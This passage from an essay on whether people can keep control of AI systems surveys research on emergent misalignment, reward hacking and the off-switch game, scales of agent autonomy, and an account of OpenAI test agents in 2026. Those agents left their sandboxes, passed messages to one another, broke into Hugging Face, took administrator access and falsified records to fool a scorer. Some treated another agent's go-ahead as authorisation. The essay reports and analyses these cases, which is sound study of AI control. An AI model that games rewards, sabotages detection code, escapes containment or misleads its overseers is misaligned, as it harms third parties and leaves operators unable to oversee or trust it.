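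During training, going to the coin and going to the right had earned the same reward. The researchers called the resulting failure goal misgeneralisation. It differs from ordinary failure because the system kept its skills and used them to reach the wrong place. It also differs from Samuel's problem with counting squares, where the target would have been a poor one, because here the target was right but the training levels were too much alike. When the researchers moved the coin in a few of every hundred training levels, the system became much more likely to collect it.

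A defender of premise 4 could point out that the repair was easy once someone knew what was wrong. But nobody could have detected the fault from the training scores, which were excellent. Halpern describes the same possibility in programs that learn to recognise cats, which might, for all anyone knows, rely on one corner pixel that happened to be lit in every cat picture. He expects researchers to work out what these programs respond to, and thinks people will then regard them as ordinary software. He may be right, but until the researchers succeed, the builders can't say what the program will do with a picture of a cat in which that pixel is dark.

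In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and received code with a security flaw, without warning. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight questions they had selected, they classed about 20 percent of its answers as misaligned. Some recommended that AI enslave people, and others gave dangerous advice to a bored user. The original model gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions they had fixed in advance, the model with the extra training gave misaligned answers about 6 percent of the time.

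They named this emergent misalignment and ran comparisons to find its cause. A model trained on secure code did not show the effect. Neither did a model trained on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. So the flawed code alone was not enough, and the apparent deceit mattered. In another version, the training examples contained flawed code only when a trigger phrase appeared. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when a question included the phrase but seldom otherwise, so an inspector who didn't know the phrase could have missed the problem.

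Before publishing, Betley and colleagues asked other researchers to rate how surprising each result on a list would be. The list included the real results, which the researchers rated as highly surprising. Their ratings are better evidence of how well people can foresee results than one programmer's surprise, because these researchers study such models for a living.

Later work has repeated the effect with other models and other kinds of bad data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on examples of risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7 percent, and the model's score on an honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. The researchers then tried to correct the model as it ran by adjusting its internal activity in a direction they had linked to honesty in the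 original model. Two versions of this method raised the honesty score to 79.4 and 74.6 percent but only partly corrected the misalignment, leaving 24.2 and 20.8 percent of answers misaligned.

Other corrections have worked better. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that further training on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore a misaligned model. There are also signs that builders could learn to predict the problem. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment is broad but affects some questions much more than others. A model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. In one case, they also varied the learning schedule, but found no strong example of a version that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned in general.

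The training data in these experiments were bad from the start, so a defender could say that the researchers had invited the bad results. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a case in which the training goal was ordinary. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks from the company's own training, rewarding it when the tests passed. The model learned to cheat, for example by making a program stop early in a way that registered as success. It then also behaved badly in settings unrelated to those tasks. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it attempted to sabotage the code about 12 percent of the time.

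The researchers could largely prevent the wider misbehaviour by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, though it still cheated there. It would be hard to guess in advance that this would help. The researchers supplied the information about cheating and chose tasks on which they knew cheating was possible, so the experiment does not show how often this happens in practice. It does show that when a company rewards a model for passing tests, which it wants, the resulting model can interfere with the company's work elsewhere.

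If directing a machine includes foreseeing what it will do, these results make premise 4 false. If directing means being able to correct the machine, the results are weaker evidence against the premise, because in each case the researchers noticed the problem and found a remedy that worked at least in part. The researchers were also studying models in a laboratory and looking for this kind of failure.

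### Defects and the people who answer for them

A defender can reply that all of these are defects. When a car's brakes fail, we expect the manufacturer to fix them and pay for the damage, and nobody says the car has escaped from its manufacturer. Halpern argues this way about military robots. Whether a computer kills someone or dispenses a candy bar, he writes, its program made it do so, and if anyone is responsible, it is the programmer or the commander who sent it, never the robot. He holds this view even when the result would horrify the programmer.

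Samuel objected to Wiener partly on these grounds. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) described the field as "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and he did not change his mind. In draft comments on an earlier paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) quoted with approval Wiener's 1952 remark that the machine's dangers came from "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not from an independent will. Samuel thought this was still true, although computers had become far more powerful than Wiener had expected. He wrote that people who took up Wiener's later fears were blaming the computer for human failings.

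There is a good practical reason to hold people responsible for what machines do. A company that must pay for the harm its machines cause has an incentive to test them properly and withdraw them when they go wrong, whereas blaming a robot gives no one a reason to be careful. The CoinRun and GPT-4o experiments do not weaken this argument. The researchers chose the training, and if they had released the models to the public, they would have been answerable for the harm.

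But someone can be responsible for a thing without controlling it. If a dog slips its lead and bites someone, its owner is responsible, partly because the dog was out of control. The same is true of a company whose oil well has blown out. Halpern comes close to this point when he concedes that a robot can follow its instructions exactly and still not do what people wanted. He also accepts that a designer may build a system with so many layers of processing that nobody can foresee how it will handle a particular situation.

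Premise 4 was supposed to show that when a machine seems to have power over people, its builders really have that power. This may well be true in the warehouse where a program sets everyone's pace, because the managers can read and change the schedule. If they could not change it, it would still be fair to blame them for installing the program, but the workers would gain nothing by appealing to them. Halpern mentions that a robot's programmer may be long gone or impossible to identify. The farmers below the dam may be right to blame the installer that went out of business, but blaming it will not keep their fields from flooding.

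## Autonomy and the power to switch a machine off

The program at the abandoned dam works without anyone directing it, which is one thing people mean when they call a machine autonomous. The word has two other common senses. In moral philosophy, it usually means choosing one's own ends, as when someone leaves the family business to study music. Some biologists use it for a system that maintains itself, like Jaeger's bacterium.

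Computer scientists use "autonomy" in more than one of these senses. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions of an AI agent. In one from 1997, an autonomous agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda", while in one from 1999, agents act autonomously to meet "their design objectives". A warehouse robot that plans its own route to a shelf fits the 1999 definition, though its only agenda is the one its owners gave it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as the capacity to act without outside direction or control, regardless of where the goals came from.

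The dam program is autonomous only in that it runs unsupervised. The company that installed it chose its target water level, and if a motor burns out, the gates will stick. The farmers have still lost practical control of their fields. They would be worse off if the program were more autonomous. If it could choose new ends, they could no longer predict when it would open the gates, and if it could repair itself, they could not wait for it to break down. But they have lost control even though it has neither ability, so proving that machines can't set their own ends or maintain themselves doesn't show that people will keep control of them.

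A program can run unsupervised without putting anyone's control at risk, though, as when it plays chess against itself all night. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore rate efficacy separately from autonomy. Efficacy covers how much a system can change its environment and whether it acts in a simulation, through people, or directly on the physical world. A financial program that recommends trades leaves the decision to a person, while one that makes the trades itself can lose money before that person has checked them.

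### Levels of autonomy

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt their scale of autonomy from one that engineers use for self-driving cars. In their scale, the "principal" is the person or group the system acts for.

| Level | What the system does | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0, none | Acts only as the principal dictates | Directs everything |
| A.1, restricted | Performs a single automated task | Directly oversees all the other tasks |
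| A.2, partial | Performs a range of tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take over at any time |
| A.3, intermediate | Performs most tasks | Gives input on critical decisions |
| A.4, high | Performs all tasks in certain circumstances | Oversees it when those circumstances don't hold |
| A.5, full | Performs all tasks | Exercises no oversight or control |

A system's autonomy level depends on both its design and the people around it. If a night supervisor stops reading the alerts, a system its owners set up for level A.4 is running at A.5, even though nobody has changed the program. At A.5 the principal loses control, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel advise against it unless the system is well aligned, limited in its capabilities and fully contained.

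Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, use a different scale, based on how much the model controls what a program does. At the bottom, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the top, which they call fully autonomous, the model writes and runs new code. A coding agent that does this while an engineer watches each step could rank at the top of their scale and well below the top of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's. Both papers conclude that people give up control as autonomy rises. Mitchell and colleagues avoid claiming agency for these systems, because AI agents are not known to have mental states. They still see serious risks, so their case does not depend on premise 2 being false.

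### How long a task an agent can finish

People leave a machine alone for longer if it can finish longer tasks. METR, a research group, measures the length of tasks an AI agent can finish, which it calls the agent's time horizon. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and records how long they take, then has the agent attempt each task several times. It fits a curve to the results to predict the agent's chance of success from the time a task takes the professionals. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time.

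Suppose an agent completes two-thirds of the tasks that take people one hour and one-third of those that take four hours. METR's curve treats every doubling of task length alike, so it puts the agent's success rate at 50 percent for two-hour tasks and 80 percent for half-hour tasks. The 50 percent figure would therefore mislead a manager who needs work done reliably.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI agent can complete by how long they take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly rejects reading it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so one may finish a person's day of work in an afternoon. An agent can also keep running for days on a task it never solves.

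*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates as four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The Opus 4.6 estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had.

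In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the result as "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it counted cheating, such as extracting the expected answer from hidden files. METR detected cheating more often with this model than with any other public model it had tested in the same standard set-up. By November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. "At least 16 hours" is therefore best read as a lower limit on the length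 of task that the best models could complete in spring 2026, for tasks of this kind and with a 50% chance of success.

The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. They are self-contained, and a program can check the results. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that succeeding half the time doesn't measure reliability, which he considers the main weakness of this kind of AI. He also objects that software tasks don't test general intelligence.

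Figures from inside the companies suggest that ordinary work is much harder for AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google published in 2026 about their own staff's use of AI. He estimates that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on METR's tests and a general index of AI ability are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert may be up to ten times faster. The remaining three- or fourfold gap probably reflects how untidy real work is.

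None of these figures covers robots, which lag well behind in physical work. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which set 50 household tasks in simulated homes, the winning entry scored 26 percent, with credit for partly finished tasks. Real homes are harder, partly because a spill there can't be undone with a reset. For now, people are more likely to lose control of something to unsupervised software than to a robot. But robots' limits offer little reassurance where software already operates the machinery, as it does at the dam.

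### Pulling the plug

Many people would answer that we can always unplug a machine. Alan Turing considered this answer in a 1951 radio talk on machines that might come to think better than we do. He imagined people keeping such machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", and thought that even then we would feel greatly humbled as a species.

Switching a machine off works only if people notice the trouble in time, those who control the switch agree to use it, they can reach every running copy, and they can manage without it. A robot lawnmower meets all four conditions. Its owner can see it heading for the flowerbed, needs nobody's permission to stop it, has only one, and can leave the grass until tomorrow. A large AI system may fail any of these conditions. The people it harms may not be the ones who control it, and its owners may disagree with them about whether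 anything is wrong. Software is easy to copy, so stopping it on one computer may leave it running on others. A hospital that relies on such a system for its records and drug orders can't simply turn it off.

Wiener's 1960 article in *Science* is mainly about whether operators notice a problem in time. He allowed that people may be able to understand, sooner or later, the workings of any machine they can build. But they may understand too late, because the machine works faster than they do. He compared them to a driver whose car hits a wall before the driver has reacted to what he sees. In another example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt because he doesn't learn that he should have stopped production until six months of unsold bottles have piled up.

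Wiener also drew a comparison with locomotor ataxia. Patients may have sound muscles but be unable to stand because they can't sense the position of their bodies. Similarly, people may have a working switch but lack the information to use it. Wiener wrote that "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

A second machine could watch the first at the same speed. Banks already use programs to block suspicious card payments, and AI companies use models to monitor other models. This answers Wiener if someone has connected the monitor, it detects the problem, and its warning either reaches a person who can act or triggers an automatic shutdown. His argument shows that people can have a switch without being in control, but not that they will always be too late to use it.

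### The off-switch game

So far the machine has done nothing to keep itself running. Russell's coffee robot is a harder case because it disables its switch. Russell also co-wrote the best-known proposal for avoiding this problem. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a robot would have reason to leave its switch alone.

In the game, a robot is considering an action. It can go ahead at once, bypassing the person in charge. It can announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot aims to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know exactly what that is.

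Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10. (These numbers are invented.) If it goes ahead, the average result is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If it waits, and the person judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is better by 4 points. The robot waits because it can learn from the person's decision whether the action would be good for her, not because it has any special respect for her authority. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, if the person always decides correctly, the robot never does worse by waiting, and does better whenever it is unsure whether the action would be good or bad.

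People make mistakes, however. Let *e* be the probability that the person makes the wrong decision, whether she blocks a good action or allows a bad one. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

This falls to 2, the value of going ahead, when *e* is 0.4. If the person is wrong more often than that, the robot does better to bypass her. At *e* = 0.5 her decision is no better than a coin toss, so being switched off gives the robot no information about whether it should have gone ahead.

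The result also depends on how sure the robot is. If it gives the action a 0.9 chance of being good, going ahead is worth 8 and waiting is worth 9 − 10*e*, where *e* is the person's error rate, so the robot waits only if she errs no more than one time in ten. At 0.99, she may err no more than once in a hundred. When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, the robot waits only if the person is wrong less often than it expects to be wrong itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot can be right to bypass people. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the child a big red off switch.

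A very capable machine might therefore have good reason to ignore people, since it would often be more certain than they are. Wiener saw a similar conflict in slavery. A master wants a slave who is both intelligent enough to help him and completely obedient, but Wiener thought nobody could fully have both. A machine might also be overconfident, and it would then see the least reason to let a person switch it off just when she most wanted to.

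The model makes several strong assumptions. It has one person, one robot and one decision, and the person must know at least roughly what the action is worth to her. She may not know this if Wiener is right about speed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for mistakes, but they assume that the person errs mostly when little is at stake. The most important assumption, restated in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), is that the robot's objective is to maximise the person's utility. A designer would like to achieve this, but if training has given a machine some other aim, such as a high score, its uncertainty about what the person wants gives it no reason to wait.

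The game still counts against the idea that any goal-directed machine must resist being switched off. Whether a machine resists depends on its goal and on how it interprets the person's attempt to stop it, and builders can influence both.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could break into software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent had to exploit a known flaw in a piece of software to obtain a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The agents worked in isolated virtual computers, without permission to use the internet or communicate with one another. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to see what the models could do.

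Some of the tasks were impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and nearly all the tasks that agents later discussed with one another came from that group. Stuck agents found ways to leave messages where other agents could read them, and then to reach the internet. From 11 to 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data. Between 13 and 19 July they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

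Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined the agents' behaviour independently. They counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). One agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they had read a published description of the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flags. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

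Nobody had asked for any of this. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and writes of "dangerous actions that no human directed". The models' written reasoning partly supports this account. One agent described the attack as "potentially outside intended scope" and continued. Another hesitated, then proceeded after a different agent sent it a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. Some refused to take part. This reasoning is imperfect evidence of why a model acted, but here it fits what the agents did.

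There is little sign of malice. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously. Some agents tried to falsify records of their own work, and about 7 percent of the transcripts in the inquiry contained small, successful tests of this. Greenblatt (2026) writes in his summary of the inquiry that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. They were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, but falsified records could also mislead a human investigator.

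### How people stopped it

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. It could not switch the agents off, because they were running on another company's computers and it did not know whose they were. It could only shut them out, which it did on 13 July, according to a blog post by Dubach. Many of the agents' runs had already ended on 12 July, and the outside investigators could not find out why. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to the police. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI identified itself as the source five days later.

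OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eleven days after the agents set up the message board they used for the attack. The company began stopping the tests that day, connected them to the Hugging Face attack on the 20th, and later locked away the internal model that had done most of the damage. In late May, a team at OpenAI had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know what those messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such warning signs.

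The incident supports Wiener's point about speed. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, of which Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000. A person who spent one minute on each of those would need about seven working weeks. But the incident also supports the reply that machines can do the monitoring. OpenAI has programs that check its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not connected them to these tests. It says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI already understood the case it tested the monitor on, so the monitor might do less well on an unfamiliar one.

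One can read the affair as a human failure. People removed the safeguards, set impossible tasks, left the monitors off and did not follow up on the warnings. OpenAI found that agents had increasingly cheated in similar ways during training, and that the training had rewarded the cheating. It also found that the models' tendency to attack computer systems in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and controls from the customer version. All this makes the company responsible and gives engineers specific problems to fix.

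OpenAI's mistakes explain why the agents could get out and why nobody stopped them, but they don't show that people directed the attack. No one at the company chose Hugging Face as a target or divided up the work. In Samuel's terms, the agents' aims derived from the task OpenAI set, but only in the way the cold bedrooms derived from the thermostat's setting. The two readings are therefore compatible.

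The incident supports both sides of the argument about the off switch. Once OpenAI knew what was happening, it could stop the agents, and neither its account nor the outside inquiry describes a struggle over shutdown. But conditions favoured shutdown, because one company ran the models, it had never released the one chiefly involved, and no customers depended on that model. Even so, OpenAI took eleven days to begin stopping the tests, and by then the attack on Hugging Face was over.

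The outside inquiry also has limits. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report, and they relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the account of how the agents under investigation were found and stopped comes largely from OpenAI and Hugging Face.

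Afterwards OpenAI paused some training of its newest models and kept its largest planned run on hold, at what it calls significant cost. It also changed its emergency rules so that staff who receive the most severe kind of alert must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Eventually the company wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown automatically, so that one program would stop another before staff had read the alert.

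## Automation, dependence and the owners of the machines

The agents that broke into Hugging Face went outside their instructions, and OpenAI stopped them once it understood what they were doing. People could also lose practical control to machines that follow instructions and that nobody wants to stop. Each decision to automate a task or a judgment that people used to make may be sensible at the time, but after enough of these decisions, people may find that they can't take the work back.

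### The clever slave

Wiener had something like this in mind when he compared machines to slaves. He wrote that a clever Greek philosopher who belonged to a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his master's actions instead of obeying his wishes. Wiener was guessing and cited no case, but the guess is plausible. If the Roman left his accounts, letters and lawsuits to the slave, he could still overrule any piece of advice, but he couldn't tell which advice was bad. After ten years he would no longer know who owed him money, and selling the slave would ruin him.

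By Pettit's definition, the master still dominates the slave because he can have the slave whipped or sold whenever he likes. But much of the practical control over the household has passed to the slave. The master depends on the slave because he has handed over the work and forgotten how to do it. He could come to depend on a machine in the same way, even though a machine, unlike the slave, may have no wishes of its own to further.

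The American political theorist Langdon Winner studied the fear of out-of-control technology in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He used the term "reverse adaptation" for people's tendency to adjust their ends to suit the means they have. For example, a school that buys a machine to mark multiple-choice tests may gradually teach more of what those tests can measure, though nobody at the school decided that essays matter less.

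*Why do we need social singularity* (Jedlička, 2026) cites Winner's book when describing technological determinism, the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and society has to follow. People could lose control through automation even if that view is false, as long as handing a task over is usually easier than taking it back.

### Why institutions serve people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Economies and states also can't run without people's work and thought, so those in charge have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because no society has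 ever been without it.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national income goes to labour. Companies supply goods such as coffee because people have money to buy them, and people have money mainly because somebody needs their work. If machines did the work more cheaply, people would earn less and have less influence over what companies make.

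The same applies to governments. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion from taxes on wages and $20 billion from taxes on profits. A strike that stops half of all paid work for a year costs it at least $40 billion. Now suppose machines do most of the work, so that taxes on wages bring in $10 billion and taxes on profits $90 billion. The same strike costs about $5 billion, provided the machines keep running. The government then has much less reason to give in, even if the strikers are just as angry and well organised.

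Some governments already live largely on income from something like oil. Kulveit and colleagues use these "rentier states" as evidence that governments become less responsive when they don't need their citizens' taxes. Norway is a partial counterexample, since it grew rich from oil and stayed a democracy. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still taxes wages. Many countries also pay pensions to people who will never work again, partly because pensioners vote. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less as politicians come to rely on AI systems to draft, interpret and carry out laws.

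Taxing the machines' profits and sharing out the money might not protect people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend on the state for their income just when the state had stopped depending on them for its revenue. Companies that profited from automation could also spend some of their profits on lobbying against limits on it.

Kulveit and colleagues extend their account to culture. Harmful ideas have always needed people to spread them, which limited the damage, because a community that adopted a sufficiently destructive idea tended to fail, and the idea disappeared with it. Programs could spread ideas without this limit. An early example they describe is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about it, so descriptions of Sydney entered the text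 that companies use to train later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. They say the actual harm was small.

People might not suffer much at first. In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich through benefits or shares in companies while a growing part of the economy serves purposes they don't set. In the worse outcome, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities. Like the Argentine ants' displacement of other ants, this would require no plan. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and not caused by any single agent. If that is right, premise 3 offers no protection, because people could lose control without anything dominating them.

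The argument depends on a large assumption about what AI will be able to do. Calculators took over arithmetic, but people still decided what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI both to carry out tasks and to decide which ones to do in nearly every field. If some essential work still needed people, they could refuse to do it, so they would keep some of the bargaining power workers have now.

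### A port that hands over its planning

In an invented example, a container port employs forty planners, who decide where ships dock and where each container goes. It installs a program that suggests a plan for every ship. In the first year the planners check each plan and change about one in five. By the third year they change one in a hundred, and many of their changes slow the work down. The port stops replacing planners who leave and keeps ten for unusual cases.

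In the fifth year, a rival port lets its own program send orders directly to the cranes and trucks, and the port begins unloading ships a third faster. Shipping lines start to move there, so the first port gives its program the same control. The planners used to group containers by destination, but the program puts each one wherever the cranes can reach it soonest, so nobody can find a container without the program.

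In the eighth year the last experienced planners retire. The local college has already closed its course, because few students wanted to train for a job that was about to disappear. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment", meaning that people stop investing in a skill because they expect machines to replace it, which makes the replacement harder to avoid. Deliveries have become so dependable that the city's supermarkets have cut their stocks from ten days' food to two.

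In the tenth year the port's directors discover that small ships now wait for days, which is ruining the island farmers who use them. The program is following the port's instruction to move as many containers an hour as possible, and large ships are quicker to unload per container. The directors vote to bring back human planners. They own the program and can switch it off, but the city would then run out of food in two days, while training the planners would take a year and sorting out the yard several weeks.

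The directors could have reversed the first handover in an afternoon. People can safely take a task back only if they can get it working again before supplies run out. The port let the necessary skills lapse, so restarting the work would take longer, and the supermarkets cut their stocks, so supplies would run out sooner, though none of them intended to make the change permanent.

The directors could still ask the supplier to change the program's target so that small ships count for more. If that works, people are still in control, although the port depends on the supplier. The directors could also train planners while the program keeps running. These remedies might fail if the supplier has closed, if nobody can predict what a new target would do, or if the port would lose its customers during the change.

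It would have been easier to keep a few planners in practice by having them run the port by hand one day a month. But this drill would have cost money every month with no visible benefit, and a rival port that skipped it could have charged less. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of competition to displace those who resist automation. A government could remove the disadvantage by requiring every port to hold the drill.

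### The case for slow adoption

The best-known reply to such scenarios is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are, so they expect it to bring large changes, but over decades. They argue that inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products and getting those products adopted are separate steps, each of which takes its own time. Electricity did little for factories' productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Large gains came only when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines and reorganised the work.

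Safety concerns also slow adoption. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of the cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had relied partly on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about fifty uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

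In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to choose which tasks to hand over to AI, and to spend more of their working time specifying and overseeing those tasks. They think companies will have good commercial reasons to oversee AI, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. They give the example of self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo pulled ahead of Cruise, which was more aggressive and lost its licence. Where companies can push the cost of accidents onto others, regulation has often ended the race to cut corners, as it did with steamboats and meatpacking.

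This argument is strong for machines that fail but weaker for the port, which became dependent on its program because the program worked so well. No accident happened that might have deterred the shipping lines or brought in an inspector. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves contrast car crashes with the harms of social media, which are hard to trace to a product and which regulators have been slow to address. A gradual loss of influence would probably be at least as hard to trace.

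Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that when a person must approve every decision, the person usually ends up approving them without scrutiny, or the system loses out to a less safe competitor. They prefer methods such as regular audits, automatic circuit breakers and designs that make actions reversible. Some of these would have helped the port, especially if the directors had asked at each stage how they would undo that step. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis and say they do not know what will follow the period they describe.

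Narayanan and Kapoor cite adoption figures from August 2024, when 40 percent of American adults used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content). Most used it only occasionally, so it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of all working hours. Generative AI reached 40 percent of adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20 percent. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a computer cost far more than access to generative AI, and that the comparison doesn't account for how many hours people spent using each. They think generative AI may even have spread more slowly, depending on the measure.

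These figures are two years old, and they suggest only that many people had begun to use generative AI but did little of their work with it. They don't measure how many decisions companies have handed over to AI. A firm counts as a user whether it has AI polish its letters or choose its suppliers. To detect disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues would like to measure the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much those systems spend without supervision.

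*AI is not normal technology* objects that AI's effects may be gradual at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. Kulveit and colleagues could make a similar reply, since their scenario is also gradual. Slow adoption gives people time to keep their skills and write rules, but they still have to use that time. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. They argue that AI does good or harm only when people deploy it, which gives companies and governments many chances to intervene, and that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems themselves. For example, a model can't remove a licensing requirement by improving its own design.

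Jedlička thinks people would use the time to resist. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe changes that reinforce one another but omit organised resistance, so in their account society slides toward catastrophe almost without a fight. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door that people can decide whether to walk through. Public opposition severely limited nuclear power in many countries, for example. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they expect the companies' growing wealth to influence both laws and public opinion.

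Which of them is right may depend on when people resist. If the port's planners had gone on strike in the third year, the port would have had to negotiate with them, but by the tenth year nobody was left to strike. Opponents of automation therefore have the most bargaining power early on, when they can point to the least harm.

### Rule by the owners

A sceptic can accept everything in the port example and still deny that the machines rule. The port's owners installed the program to make money, so on this view, if anyone rules the farmers, it is the company. Machines would then be one more way for some people to get power over others.

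C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar who wrote the Narnia books, argued in *The Abolition of Man*, based on lectures he gave in 1943, that what people call mankind's power over nature is really "a power exercised by some men over other men with Nature as its instrument". Aeroplanes and radio gave some people new powers, but they also made everyone a target for bombs and propaganda. His least obvious example was contraception, which gives the living power over later generations by letting them decide who will exist. Someone applying this to robots would ask who owns them and what the owners can now do to everyone else.

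In her chapter *Robots Should Be Slaves*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2010) argues that robots should be servants. She does not mean that they should be people whom somebody owns, because a robot can be a servant without being a person. People design, make, own and operate robots, and she holds that they also set robots' goals, either directly or by specifying how the robots learn. She warns that treating robots as persons leads people to misplace responsibility and to dehumanise real human beings. In a 2016 addition to her blog post *clones should not be slaves*, she accepts that nobody should own a being with moral claims of its own. She concludes that people should not manufacture such beings, since in practice they will own whatever they manufacture.

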